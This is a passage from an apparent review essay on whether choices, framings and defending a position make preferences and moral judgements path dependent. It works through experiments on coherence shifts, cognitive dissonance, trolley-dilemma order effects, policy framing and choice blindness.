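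Among people who rated the snacks and then clicked on the one they preferred, the spread was 4.0 points during the choice and 2.1 in the final ratings. Among those whose slider ratings served as the choice, it was 6.5 and 2.2. Roughly a third to a half of the shift remained at the end of a session of about 45 minutes. Lee and Holyoak concede that some people may have pushed the sliders apart to make sure the computer registered their choice. That could have inflated the 6.5, but people who clicked on a picture had no reason to do this.

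| Study | What people rated | Delay | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Holyoak | Whole snacks | Later in the same session | A third to a half of the shift |
| Simon and colleagues, second experiment | Features of jobs | 10 to 15 minutes | Nothing clear in three groups of four |
| Simon and colleagues, first experiment | Features of jobs | 1 week | No shift in liking, perhaps some in weight |
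| Coppin and colleagues | Whole odours | 1 week | Most or all of the shift |
| *The Elasticity of Preferences* | Features of options | 6 to 8 weeks | Very little |
| Sharot and colleagues | Whole holidays | 2.5 to 3 years | Higher ratings of chosen places |

### Why the results clash

Chen and Risen's artefact may account for part of the disagreement, because it does not fade. In the Lisbon example the first rating was the mistaken one, so every later rating will differ from it by the same amount on average, whether it comes after ten minutes or ten years. A study that doesn't correct for this will tend to find a lasting change, and the first two odour experiments didn't correct for it. The artefact may also have inflated the shift that remained in the snack experiment. Suppose it contributed 1 point to both the 4.0 and the 2.1. The genuine shift would then have fallen from 3.0 to 1.1, and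 only 37% of it would have survived instead of 53%. Lee and Holyoak used simulations to rule out the artefact as the whole explanation of their results, but they accept that noise probably caused some of the spread.

By the same reasoning, the artefact can't explain why the job ratings went back to where they started. It also can't explain the result of Coppin and colleagues' third experiment, because the participants chose blind and their choices couldn't reflect what they already liked. The 23 participants had to choose exactly ten of 20 smells to pay for, at five francs each, and they made each decision before they knew what the smell would be. Among the smells they had earlier rated as unpleasant, they rated those they had paid for more favourably than the others, both straight afterwards and a week later. The report of this experiment contains an error, because it describes the change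 in the effect over the week as not significant but prints a p-value below 0.001 beside it. The effect was clearly still present after a week, but its size may have changed.

Another difference is that participants in the studies with lasting effects answered questions about whole options, while Simon and his colleagues asked theirs about features. This could matter because someone might keep thinking of Lisbon as a place she would love to visit without caring any more than before about sunshine or old buildings.

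Some results do not fit this distinction. The ratings of whole snacks lost at least half their spread within the hour. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, experimenters secretly swapped some of the faces people had chosen. People rated each face as a whole, but no differences in attractiveness ratings remained after two weeks. Coppin and colleagues cite an experiment by Svenson and Benthorn in which people's ratings of the most important features of a chosen product, such as a stereo, rose after a week but not immediately.

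Remembering a choice seems to matter less than one might expect. In the second odour experiment, the shift appeared a week later even for pairs where people could not correctly say which odour they had chosen. They also picked the same odour again 79% of the time, against 82% when they remembered. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because they may simply have preferred that odour all along. Sharot and colleagues raise the possibility, which nobody has excluded, that people remember the last rating they gave, perhaps unconsciously. All their participants had rated the destinations straight after choosing. If that rating preserved the change, a choice may last because people state their new preference afterwards.

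Sample size probably explains more. With nine people, an average change is significant at the usual threshold only if it is at least 0.77 of a standard deviation, nearly twice the pooled effect of 0.40. A study this small would usually miss a true effect of ordinary size, and when it did detect one, the effect would look much bigger than it was. But small samples also weaken the evidence that the effect fades completely. With 28 people the threshold is about 0.39, so a study would miss a remaining shift of 0.3 more often than not. The findings that the shift was still present after three years and that it was gone after a week are both compatible with a small lasting shift that neither study could measure properly.

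No one in the holiday or job experiments received what they chose, which Simon and his colleagues name as a limitation. However, real stakes don't change the results in a consistent direction. In a 1964 study by Elaine Walster, new army recruits chose between jobs they would actually do. According to Coppin and colleagues' summary, the recruits seemed to regret the choice after four minutes, favoured the chosen job after 15, and showed no change after 90. Gilbert and Ebert gave people a print to keep and found that those who could not swap it still liked it more 11 days later. None of these older studies corrected for the artefact.

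The most telling study followed graduate business students who took real jobs. Victor Vroom and Edward Deci found that students came to see their chosen employer as less attractive during the first year, and that this lower opinion lasted for the next two and a half years. According to Sharot and colleagues, the students' ratings of the employers they had turned down also stayed lower. The students tested their high opinion of the chosen employer every working day, but never tested their low opinion of the others. So in real life, a choice may be more likely to have a lasting effect on opinions of the rejected options, where the holiday experiment found no significant change. This fits Hoeffler and colleagues' finding that a good early experience makes people explore less, and it suggests that information about the rejected option would help most.

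### How fast coherence shifts fade

The job and snack experiments give only a rough estimate of retention, because they compare people with their own earlier ratings and not with a group randomly nudged the other way. For the choice between promotion and friends, retention after ten minutes was 0.17 divided by 0.72, or about 24%. For the two store chains, it was about 90% after nearly 15 minutes. If each shift decayed at a steady rate, it would halve every five minutes for the first choice and every hour and three-quarters for the second. At either rate, almost nothing would remain after a week.

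Steady decay can't be the whole story if the residue in the snack ratings, or the three-tenths of the gap in weights after a week, is real. Lee and Holyoak suggest that a shift during a choice has two parts. One is an exaggeration that makes deciding easier and then deflates. The other is a real refinement in what the person thinks of the options, which may last. This can be written as

$$r(t) = (1-b)\,2^{-t/h} + b$$

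where $r(t)$ is the fraction left after time $t$, $h$ is the time in which the temporary part halves, and $b$ is the fraction that stays. The experiments on jobs put $h$ somewhere between minutes and a couple of hours. They suggest that $b$ is at most about 0.3 for weights and close to zero for liking of features. In the earlier invented example of career and loyalty, the first choice decided the second only if retention was above 0.5. With a $b$ of 0.3 or less, a woman who received a second offer the next morning might already decide it as if the first had never come.

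The lasting part also need not be path dependence. Suppose she thinks hard about the offer and realises how much she dislikes living far from her friends. She would have realised this whether or not some accident tipped her towards going. Lee and Holyoak found signs of such learning. In about a fifth of the difficult choices, people appeared to change their minds, choosing the snack they had first rated lower and then rating it higher at the end. This was more common than the inconsistencies one would expect from careless rating or choosing.

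Fading can also cause problems, because a person decides when the chosen option looks best, and a few hours later the decision may seem as close as it did at the start. Simon and his colleagues think this could explain some regret, as well as the unworn clothes in people's wardrobes. The moment of decision can therefore be a bad time to sign a contract. But fading also means that someone who waits a week before committing herself will see the conflict more or less as she did before she leaned either way.

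These researchers expect shifts to last longer in two situations. One is when a person keeps reconsidering a decision, as a car owner might if she regrets her purchase at every visit to the petrol station. In the job experiments, the employers had moved out of state by the time of the retest, so there was nothing left to reconsider. The other is when the decision is about something new, such as a first-time parent's choice of pushchair, because people may remember what they learn about their own preferences. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, describe a common view among researchers that people construct their preferences when they are new to a field. If that is right, students choosing between salaries and commutes, which they already understand, are poor subjects for studying formative moments.

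### Arbitrary first prices

Research on prices does look at new experiences, and it gives more support to path dependence. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), the economists Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked students whether they would buy goods such as wine and chocolates for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students with the highest numbers offered roughly three times as much as those with the lowest, although they all knew the number had nothing to do with the goods.

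In a further experiment, the effect spread to later decisions. Participants said whether they would listen to an unpleasant noise for a small payment, and then how much they would need to be paid to hear noises of various lengths. Those who had started with a higher figure kept asking for more. Everyone wanted more money for longer noises, as people with definite preferences would, but the overall level of their prices depended on the arbitrary first figure. This pattern is called coherent arbitrariness. When later noises came with different suggested prices, the first price still had the most influence.

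In this design, unlike in most of the free-choice experiments, chance sets the starting point and the later cases differ from the first. *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, a follow-up by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, found that people sometimes have no existing sense of whether an experience is good or bad, even after sampling it. An outside cue can then settle the question for them.

Other economists have had trouble reproducing the effect at its original strength. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, 2012) found only weak effects of arbitrary prices on what people would pay or accept for ordinary goods and lotteries. *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (Maniadis, Tufano and List, 2014) repeated the noise experiment and found a smaller difference that could have been due to chance. The original experiments also each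 took place in a single session, so they can show that a first number affects the next few decisions but not that its effect lasts until the next day. And most people have never had to think about the price of a noise, whereas the woman with the job offer is unsure only how to trade her work against her partner. Her accidental starting point might be a friend's remark about what a reasonable person would give up.

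## Experiments on moral choices and moral judgements

Temptation involves more of a person's values than putting a price on an unpleasant noise, which involves few. A child who wants to win a prize and also wants to be honest faces a value conflict when cheating is the easiest way to win. In *Changes in moral attitudes following temptation*, Mills (1958) put sixth-graders in this position. He asked them what they thought of cheating, then gave them a contest they could hardly win honestly and let them believe that nobody would catch them. When he asked again the next day, the children who had cheated were more lenient about cheating than before, and those who had resisted were stricter.

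Dissonance theory predicts this result. Two children with nearly the same opinion of cheating could end up with very different opinions because one cheated and the other didn't. But the children chose for themselves whether to cheat, and asking their opinions before and after controls only for lasting differences between them, not for anything that changed in between. If a friend told a boy on the morning of the contest that everyone cheats, he might cheat that day and sound more lenient the next, even if cheating itself had no effect on his opinion.

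Freedman (1965), in *Long-term behavioral effects of cognitive dissonance*, controlled the conditions more tightly and waited much longer. He told children not to play with a very desirable toy robot, threatening some severely and others mildly, and then left each child alone with it. Nearly all of them obeyed. Several weeks later, those who had resisted got another chance to play with the robot, this time with no threat. About a third of the mildly threatened children played with it, compared with two-thirds or more of the severely threatened ones. In a comparison condition, the experimenter stayed in the room the first time, so the children had little temptation to resist, and the severity of the threat made no clear difference later.

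The usual explanation is that a severe threat gives a child enough reason to leave the toy alone, while a child who hears a mild threat has to find another reason, such as that the toy isn't much fun. *Changing Attitudes by Changing Behavior*, a textbook chapter, describes a similar experiment in which children rated the toy before and after. Those who had heard only the mild threat liked it less the second time.

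Freedman's result is unusual because the children in both groups had settled the conflict in the same way. The groups differed in how they could explain having done so, and that difference still affected their behaviour weeks later. But the later test used the same toy robot, so the mild threat may have put the children off only that toy. Nobody tested whether they had become more obedient or better at resisting other temptations.

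### Does it matter whether people choose freely?

Freedman's explanation assumes that people change their minds when they cannot attribute their behaviour to outside pressure. Psychologists have mostly tested this assumption by asking people to write essays arguing for something they oppose, and reminding some of them that they are free to refuse. This procedure is called induced compliance. According to FORRT's *Cognitive Dissonance*, a chapter in an open textbook, early researchers came to regard free choice as necessary for the effect, partly because it distinguished dissonance from rival explanations.

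Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) report by far the largest test in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*. They based it on a 1983 experiment with only 30 participants, which had found a very large effect (d = 2.40). They recruited 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. At most of the laboratories, students were told that their university was considering a substantial rise in tuition fees and wrote arguments in favour of it for a committee. Some were simply told to begin. Others were told that taking part was completely up to them, agreed aloud and signed a form. A control group, also free to refuse, suggested other policies for the committee to look into. Most of the laboratories had asked students their opinion of the policy at least a week earlier.

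| Group | Felt free to refuse (1–9) | Support for the policy afterwards (1–9) | Change in support | Felt conflicted (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for it, free to refuse | 6.50 | 2.60 | +1.00 | 2.61 |
| Argued for it, told to begin | 4.44 | 2.66 | +0.97 | 2.66 |
| Wrote about other policies, free to refuse | 6.91 | 2.14 | +0.47 | 1.89 |

The reminder made students feel much freer to refuse, but it had no detectable effect on their opinions. The estimated effect on support afterwards was d = −0.03 (95% interval −0.10 to 0.04), so any effect in the predicted direction is probably tiny. Students who argued for the policy became somewhat more favourable to it than those who wrote about something else (d = 0.26). Their support rose by one point, but about half of that rise would probably have happened anyway, since support also rose by 0.47 in the control group.

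These results count against the versions of dissonance theory that stress free choice, which predict that the woman with the job offer would revalue her options more if nobody had pressed her. They fit better with Festinger's original idea that inconsistency alone is enough. Students who argued against their own opinion felt more uncomfortable and conflicted than the control group. But among those who argued for the policy with a reminder that they could refuse, students who reported more discomfort supported it less afterwards. If people changed their minds to relieve discomfort, one would expect the opposite. Vaidis and colleagues warn against reading too much into this, because they did not design the study to test the role of feelings. The students may also have persuaded themselves by thinking up arguments.

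The replication does not overturn other dissonance findings. It did not test choices between two attractive options, where the pooled evidence still shows a moderate effect, and reminding people that they are free to choose differs from making a threat milder. But it weakens the theory that made Freedman's result seem unsurprising, and that result comes from a single 1965 experiment, which needs repeating before anyone relies on it. In *When Replication Fails*, a reply to comments on the replication, Sleegers (2024) points to underpowered studies across dissonance research and expresses "substantial concerns about the reliability" of induced compliance. The students also gave their opinions straight after writing, so the replication can't show whether the small effect of arguing lasted.

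### The order in which people meet two dilemmas

Many experiments on moral judgement use a pair of invented cases. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander throws a switch that diverts it to another track, where it will kill one. In the other, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Most people would throw the switch but not push the man. The cases are far-fetched, but they produce real value conflicts. The psychologist Audun Dahl and his colleagues interviewed 432 adolescents and adults about the two cases. UC Santa Cruz's *Moral decision making is rife with internal conflict, say developmental psychologists* reports that people found both extremely hard and felt torn even about the switch.

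The order of the cases affects people's answers. People who have just said it is wrong to push the man tend to judge throwing the switch more harshly than people who consider the switch first. A likely reason is that someone who has condemned killing one person to save five finds it awkward to approve of it a minute later. Judgements about pushing depend less on the order.

Professional philosophers show order effects too. In 2012, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman compared them with other academics and with people outside universities, and found that order affected all three groups to a similar degree. Order also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. One was the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it can be permissible to cause a harm as a side effect when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means. This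 doctrine would justify treating the switch and footbridge cases differently, so a philosopher who has just judged them alike has less reason to accept it.

In 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants pause and encouraged them to think about other versions of the case, but this did not reduce the effect. The effect was also no smaller among philosophers who said they already knew the trolley problem, had a stable opinion about it or were experts on it.

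These experiments come closer than Freedman's to showing path dependence in a person's values. The experimenters randomised which case people saw first, the later case was a different one, and the order affected the principles people said they held. This also happened in people who had known the problem for years, so the effect doesn't depend on seeing the problem for the first time. However, the experimenters didn't randomise people's verdicts. Nearly everyone who starts with the footbridge case condemns pushing, so the results show that an early case can shape a principle, but not what would have happened if the same person had decided that case the other way. Participants also endorsed the principles in the same session, so the effect may have been gone by the next day.

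A difference between two groups doesn't show how many individuals would change their answers. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) made this criticism of research on irrelevant influences on moral judgement in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, and tested four such influences by questioning the same people under different conditions. They concluded that the results strengthened the case against relying on some moral judgements. *Moral preference reversals*, by Landy, Lemli and colleagues, reports six studies with 719 people in total, which found that the way researchers asked for a judgement could affect which of two acts people judged more moral.

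### One counterexample and a principle

A case can also give someone a reason to doubt a principle. Most people strongly agree that in matters of life and death one should do whatever saves the most lives, but hardly anyone thinks a surgeon should kill a healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, tested whether considering the surgeon's case would make people less sure of the principle, and whether the change would last.

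The researchers recruited 195 people online one morning. Everyone judged six short stories, and for some people the last was the surgeon's case. They then rated the principle by moving a marker along an unnumbered line, which made the rating hard to remember and repeat. About six hours later, the researchers invited everyone back for another rating, and 67 came. Among these 67, people who had read the surgeon's case agreed with the principle less than the others did, both immediately (d = 0.79) and in the evening (d = 0.59).

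The second figure is about 75% of the first, which suggests that most of the change remained after six hours, though 67 people are too few to tell whether it faded at all. The change still lasted much longer than most of the shifts in the job-choice experiments. The early rating could have helped to preserve it, as may have happened in the holiday experiment. Horne and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which people rated the principle only after a delay, and concluded from the two experiments that the change persists for several hours.

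A revision that lasts isn't necessarily lock-in. The people who had read the surgeon's case had a reason for doubt that the others lacked but could have quickly learned by reading the same story. By contrast, philosophers who have considered both trolley cases have the same information whichever case they saw first, so a difference in their principles is harder to justify.

In 2016, the psychologists Keith Holyoak and Derek Powell offered a framework that covers both findings by applying the idea behind coherence shifts to morality. On this view, a principle can support a verdict, but a firm verdict on the surgeon's case can also weaken a principle.

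Runagall-McNaull, Kashima and Laham (2024), in *A coherence-based approach to moral trade-offs*, tested these ideas with a more realistic conflict. They asked 251 people in Britain to imagine leading a developing country and deciding whether to approve a coal mine. One adviser argued for the mine and another against it. Their 14 claims included facts, such as how many jobs the mine would create, and values, such as whether the government should put human welfare or the environment first. Participants rated each claim before they saw the dilemma and again after deciding. They split almost evenly, with 132 against the mine and 118 for it. Between the two ratings, their views on the claims moved towards the side they chose.

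A second study, with 600 students, found the same pattern when the researchers asked for a verdict only after the final ratings. The pattern disappeared when students read about the country's coal, poverty and environment without any suggestion that these concerns conflicted, and when they read about the history of pasta. So reading about the concerns polarises people's beliefs only if the concerns are presented as conflicting, but nobody has to ask people to resolve the conflict.

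The researchers distinguished two properties that a person's beliefs might have. If each belief has a strength from −1 to 1, the beliefs on one side are coherent to the extent that their strengths are similar, and consistent with a verdict to the extent that the ones favouring it are strong. For two beliefs with strengths $a_1$ and $a_2$ that support the chosen side:

$$\text{coherence} = 1 - |a_1 - a_2| \qquad \text{consistency} = a_1 + a_2$$

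Two strengths of 0.8 give a consistency of 1.6 and a coherence of 1.0, while strengths of 1.0 and 0.6 give the same consistency but a coherence of 0.6. In both studies, the more consistent people's beliefs were with their verdict after the shift, the more confident they felt, whereas coherence did not predict confidence. People therefore seem to base their confidence partly on beliefs that changed while they were deciding. If confident people are less inclined to reconsider, a coherence shift could make the verdict it helped to produce last longer. However, Runagall-McNaull and colleagues took all their measurements in one session, and nobody has shown that this kind of confidence outlasts the shift.

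### Giving the same person the same dilemma again

Many moral verdicts change within about a week even when nothing relevant has happened, which we wouldn't expect if those verdicts locked people in. In the six dilemmas that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong used, including the footbridge and the surgeon, an average of 14% of ratings crossed from one side of the scale to the other in that time. These reversals were large, averaging 3.6 points on a seven-point scale. Another 11% or so of ratings moved onto or off the midpoint. Just over half of the participants reversed at least one verdict.

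Most of these reversals look like wavering or careless answers. The researchers gave 241 of the participants the same dilemmas a third time, again after about a week. A considered change of mind should last, as the revised principle did for at least some hours in the experiments by Horne and his colleagues. But people who had reversed a verdict between the first two rounds were much more likely than others to reverse it again. Only about a fifth of the reversals came from people who said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind, and scores on a test of open-minded thinking did not predict who would reverse.

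In the kidney experiments by Boerstler and colleagues, carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason people changed their answers. People took longer when they chose a patient they did not usually choose. For one divisive pair, these unusual choices took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual ones. The researchers also estimated how much weight each person gave to features such as years of life gained and time on the waiting list. The closer the two patients' weighted totals were, the more often a person switched between them. Some people may have been indifferent between the two patients, a stable attitude that would produce unstable answers.

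These experiments also give some idea of whether a person's weights or rules hold steady from day to day. The researchers fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session, then used it to predict that person's choice for every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, the predictions matched on 79.6% of pairs when two models came from the same person on different days, and on 73.4% when they came from different people. When the models were fitted to simulated answers that always followed one fixed rule, their predictions matched on only 88.6% of pairs, so some of the disagreement comes from the method itself. People's consistency with themselves was therefore only about two-fifths of the way from the 73.4% found between different people to the 88.6% expected from perfect consistency.

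That figure probably understates how consistent people are. The models used to compare a person with herself each drew on one session, so they contained more error than the models used to compare different people, which drew on all their sessions. Still, the gap between real people and the fixed rule suggests that people weighed the patients differently from one session to the next.

Reversals on this scale are strong evidence against lock-in of verdicts, at least for closely balanced cases involving strangers. A person who changes her answer when nothing has changed can almost certainly change it when she has a reason. The steadier verdicts aren't evidence of lock-in either, since lasting values could explain them.

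A person's verdicts on particular cases can change while her moral rules stay fixed. She may be firmly committed to never using one person as a means to save others, yet waver over whether diverting poisonous gas into a room with one worker counts as doing so. Questionnaires give a little evidence on whether rules are more stable than verdicts. Correlations between two rounds of answers to general moral statements ranged from 0.68 to 0.82 in one study that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong review and from 0.46 to 0.75 in another. The correlation for their own dilemmas was 0.66. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, compared the two kinds of judgement directly and found them about equally stable.

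General moral beliefs therefore don't seem much steadier than verdicts. But people lose nothing by agreeing with a printed statement, whereas they can lose a great deal by abandoning a personal rule of the kind Nozick describes. The experiments did not involve such rules, so they don't show whether one would lock a person in.

### The missing experiment

Few studies come close to randomising a real moral decision and then giving people a new case months later. Freedman's experiment included real behaviour and a delay of weeks, but the later test used the same toy. Experiments on the order of dilemmas present a new case, but within minutes. Researchers could combine real behaviour, a long delay and a new case by studying volunteers who have time to help either a friend or a stranger, but not both. They could randomise whose needs each volunteer hears about first, and months later ask the volunteer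 to divide their time between a different pair.

Such an experiment would need many people. Suppose the arbitrary order leads 60% of one group and 40% of the other to help the friend rather than the stranger, and that choosing the friend still shifts later decisions by 0.4 standard deviations after six months, which would be a remarkably durable effect. Only a fifth of the people would have decided differently because of the order, so the average gap between the groups would be 0.08 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap, researchers would need about 2,450 people in each group at the six-month follow-up. If only a third returned, as in the experiment with the surgeon's case, they would have to recruit more than 14,000, about three times the combined total from the 39 laboratories.

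## Experiments on early framing and on defending a position

Political scientists have run experiments close to the missing one, but on opinions about public policy instead of decisions in people's own lives. The researchers randomly assign which side of an issue people hear first, present the other side some weeks later, and see who changes their mind.

The messages in these studies are frames, which emphasise one consideration in an issue over others. In an experiment by Nelson, Clawson and Oxley (1997), people read an editorial and said whether they would let a hate group hold a public rally. Those who read about free speech were more tolerant of the rally than those who read about the risk to public safety. Most people care about both, so the editorials probably changed how much weight people gave each value, not whether they held it. *A Source of Bias in Public Opinion Stability* (Druckman,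 Fein and Leeper, 2012) defines a framing effect as a change of attitude that comes from a change in the relative weights of competing considerations. When people hear each side's strongest frame at the same time, the two tend to cancel out.

Framing can therefore influence a close conflict between values before the person has decided anything. The woman with the job offer might first mention it to a friend who says she has earned it, or to one who asks what will happen to her partner. Which friend she tells first could change how much weight she gives to the job and to her partner, at least for that evening.

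### When the latest message wins

In most real debates, people hear the two sides at different times. Dennis Chong and James Druckman studied this in 2010, using opinions on the Patriot Act (an American anti-terrorism law) and on limits to urban sprawl. Some people first read that limiting sprawl would preserve open space, and others that it would make housing more expensive. Later, many of them read the opposing argument. Most often, the effect of the first message faded and the second prevailed. For example, people who read about open space and then about housing costs ended up opposing the limits. Psychologists call this a recency effect, and the opposite, where the first message prevails, a primacy effect.

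Opinions like these depend on history only in a shallow sense, because the next message will replace the current one too. But participants who formed strong opinions when they read the first message were influenced mainly by that message, not the later one. The recency effect was also weaker for the Patriot Act than for urban sprawl. Chong and Druckman, in *Counter-Framing Effects*, similarly report that people who are motivated to form a strong opinion from a first frame tend, under some conditions, to defend that opinion against an opposing frame.

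### What people read after a first frame

In nearly all such experiments, people read only what the researchers give them and learn little about the issue between sessions. Druckman and colleagues suspected that this caused the recency effect. They recruited 547 students and local residents for four weekly sessions between November 2010 and February 2011. The issue was whether the government should provide health insurance for everyone. One frame emphasised inequality and favoured government insurance, while the other emphasised cost and opposed it. In a pretest, people had rated the two frames about equally effective.

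Participants read two articles with one frame in the first session and two with the opposite frame in the last. In each of the two middle sessions, one group read eight articles on unrelated subjects, such as 3-D films. Another read four unrelated articles and four more that used their first frame. The rest had 15 minutes to read whatever they liked from a list of 35 articles, whose titles made the subject and frame clear. Four of the articles used their first frame, four used the opposite one, and the others covered different arguments or subjects.

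The table gives average support for government insurance on a seven-point scale.

| Reading in the middle sessions | Order of frames | Support, first session | Support, last session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated articles | Inequality, then cost | 5.43 | 4.47 |
| Unrelated articles | Cost, then inequality | 3.75 | 5.35 |
| More of the first frame | Inequality, then cost | 5.63 | 5.40 |
| More of the first frame | Cost, then inequality | 3.50 | 3.82 |
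| Free choice | Inequality, then cost | 5.56 | 5.19 |
| Free choice | Cost, then inequality | 3.74 | 3.95 |

People who had read nothing relevant in between switched sides, but those who could choose their reading did not. The gap between the two free-choice groups was 1.82 points at the start and 1.24 three weeks later, so about 68% of it remained after the delay and an attempt to reverse it. Repetition by the researchers preserved slightly more, about 74%. The result was clearer for people who began with the cost frame. Those who began with the inequality frame and chose their own reading ended at 5.19, which was not reliably higher than the 4.95 of people who read nothing about health care at any session.

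This experiment comes closer than any earlier one to combining all four features of a test for lock-in. The researchers assigned the first frame at random, followed participants for three weeks, and tried to change their minds. Immigration and taxes, which also set equality against cost, served as something like new cases. The first frame shifted opinions on these issues too, and the shifts lasted in the same groups that kept their views on health care. But the researchers had also asked about immigration and taxes in the first session, so participants may have been repeating old answers. No one made a decision with consequences. The attempt at reversal consisted of two news articles, which changed the minds of people who had read nothing relevant in between but are still a weak reason to reconsider. The study doesn't show whether an hour with a well-informed opponent would have changed more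 minds.

### How an early view protects itself

The people who chose their own reading opened about eight articles per session, and only about one of these used either health care frame. People who had started with one frame chose more articles that used it. Those who had started with inequality read 1.09 more inequality articles than cost articles in the second session and 0.95 more in the third. Those who had started with cost read 0.70 more cost articles than inequality articles in the second session and 0.84 more in the third. People who had seen both frames at the start, or neither, read about as many articles with one frame as with the other.

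These participants also judged the opposing articles in the last session to be less effective than the control group judged theirs, whereas people who had read only unrelated articles did not. Average certainty in the free-choice groups rose from 3.34 to 4.44 after the inequality frame and from 3.30 to 4.15 after the cost frame, but barely changed among people who had read nothing relevant. The paper describes the certainty scale as five-point in one place and seven-point in another. The more certain people were, the less likely they were to leave an email address for more information about health care.

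An early view can therefore last partly because it affects what a person looks at next. A woman whose first conversation was about how well she had done might spend the week looking up flats and colleagues in the new city. By the time someone raises her partner's situation, she knows a lot about one option and has stopped looking. Hoeffler and colleagues found that people also narrowed their search after a good early experience, but here people only had to read two articles.

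The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself. The researchers randomly assigned who could choose their reading, so access to relevant articles must have helped preserve the first view. But they did not randomly assign which articles people read, and the balance of that reading only weakly predicted final opinions after accounting for initial ones. Simply thinking about health care again might explain much of the effect. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a group that started with one frame and then had to read both sides equally, which this experiment lacked.

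Certainty can also grow without bias. People who saw both frames in the first session and then chose their own reading became more certain (from 3.42 to 4.10), although their average opinion hardly moved. They received no one-sided message at the end, so nobody knows whether they would have resisted one. Druckman and colleagues also expect different results for obscure issues, where people have less reason to look anything up. Most people would look things up before moving to another city, so selective reading is probably at least as relevant to personal dilemmas as to health policy.

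### Arguing for an answer one never gave

Reading in favour of a view can strengthen it, and defending it aloud may too. The effect of defending a view is hard to test because people usually defend what they already believe. A group at Lund University in Sweden gets around this by secretly altering the record of what people chose. Many people then accept the altered choice as their own and explain why they made it, an effect the group calls choice blindness.

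Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, asked 40 people which face was more attractive in each of 15 pairs of photographs of women. For six of the pairs, participants then picked up the chosen photograph and explained their choice. In three of the six, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected. Participants noticed at most a third of the swaps, even counting those they mentioned only at the end. When they chose from the same pairs again later in the session, they repeated their original choice 93.3% of the time if there had been no swap and 56.6% of the time if there had been one. After swaps they had not noticed, they repeated it 43.8% of the time, so they more often picked the face they had originally rejected.

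The comparison between 93.3% and 56.6% is more trustworthy because the experimenters decided which pairs to swap. People may have missed a swap because they had little preference between the two faces, which would make them more likely to switch anyway. Johansson and colleagues also tested whether people came to prefer the rejected face just because they had looked at it for longer. They had some participants look at the rejected face for ten seconds, knowing they hadn't chosen it. These participants kept to their first choice 78.3% of the time, compared with about 62% for people who had been tricked. Believing they had chosen the face therefore seems to matter, as Bem's self-perception theory would predict.

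All this happened within one session, and the study of swapped faces mentioned earlier found no lasting effect on attractiveness ratings. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) did find a lasting effect on political opinions. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* reports two experiments, with 140 and 232 participants. People marked on a line from 0 to 100 how far they agreed with 12 statements about Swedish policy, such as a proposal to return control of elementary schools from local councils to the state. The experimenter then went through four of the answers with them. The software had moved two of these across the midpoint, so that someone who had opposed the proposal now appeared to support it. Half the participants only had to read out and confirm each answer. The others also had to say why they held that view.

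Participants could press a button to correct an altered answer. They corrected about half of the altered answers and accepted the rest. They rated the same statements again on paper a few minutes later and once more after about a week. After a week, 41% of the accepted altered answers in the first experiment and 47% in the second were still on the opposite side of the line from the original. Among answers the software had not altered, 12% and 17% were on the opposite side.

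People also shifted further when they gave reasons. In the combined estimates from both experiments, people who had only confirmed an altered answer were about 20 points from their original position a few minutes later and 10 points from it after a week. People who had argued for the answer were about 30 points away at first and 20 after a week. The shift after a week was twice as large among those who gave reasons, but both groups had moved back by about 10 points. Arguing for the answer therefore seems to have increased the initial shift without slowing the return.

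These figures cover only the altered answers that people accepted, and acceptance was not random. Participants had been less confident about those answers from the start. Those who had to give reasons also corrected slightly more of the alterations, perhaps because they found they had no reasons to give. The answers they did accept may therefore have been on questions where their views were weakest, which would exaggerate the effect of arguing. Across all the altered answers, corrected or not, the extra effect of giving reasons was small and could have been due to chance.

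The same approach gives a better estimate of how much of the change lasted. Altered answers as a group had shifted by 12.8 points more than unaltered ones in the first experiment and 12.1 points more in the second. After a week, the differences were 4.6 and 7.3 points, so about 36% and 60% of the shift remained. If the shifts faded at a steady rate, they would halve every four to nine days. Most of the shifts in the job-choice experiments faded much faster. Even at the slower rate, a single episode would have little effect after a few months unless something renewed the new view or part of it never faded.

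Unaltered answers, meanwhile, barely moved all week, yet the same people changed position on other questions once they believed they had said something different.

Deeper convictions may also be open to this kind of influence. In *I once was blind*, McKay, Hall and colleagues (2025) altered people's answers to questions such as whether there is life after death and whether religion is a force for good in the world. In three studies, a substantial share of participants endorsed and justified the reversed answers. The effect on religious attitudes measured afterwards was large (d > 1), and religious people were no less likely than atheists to notice the changes.

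### Did they really not notice?

Most of these results depend on what people say, and people may not mention something they noticed. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) reports two experiments at the University of Tübingen that tested for this. In one, 41 people chose the more beautiful of two photographs on a computer, which later showed them the wrong photograph eight times. They objected to 56% of these swaps at the time. After the researchers revealed that there had been swaps, participants correctly picked out 84% of them. Their pupils, which widen with surprise, also widened at swaps they had not mentioned. Ten people never objected, and nine of them said they had assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

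The results with faces were less clear. The 23 participants in the other experiment reported 60% of the swaps at the time but could identify only 43% afterwards, and they neither reported nor remembered about a quarter. The Swedish group had also described eye-tracking results in which pupils did not widen at unreported swaps. So some people probably miss the swap altogether, while others notice it and go along with it.

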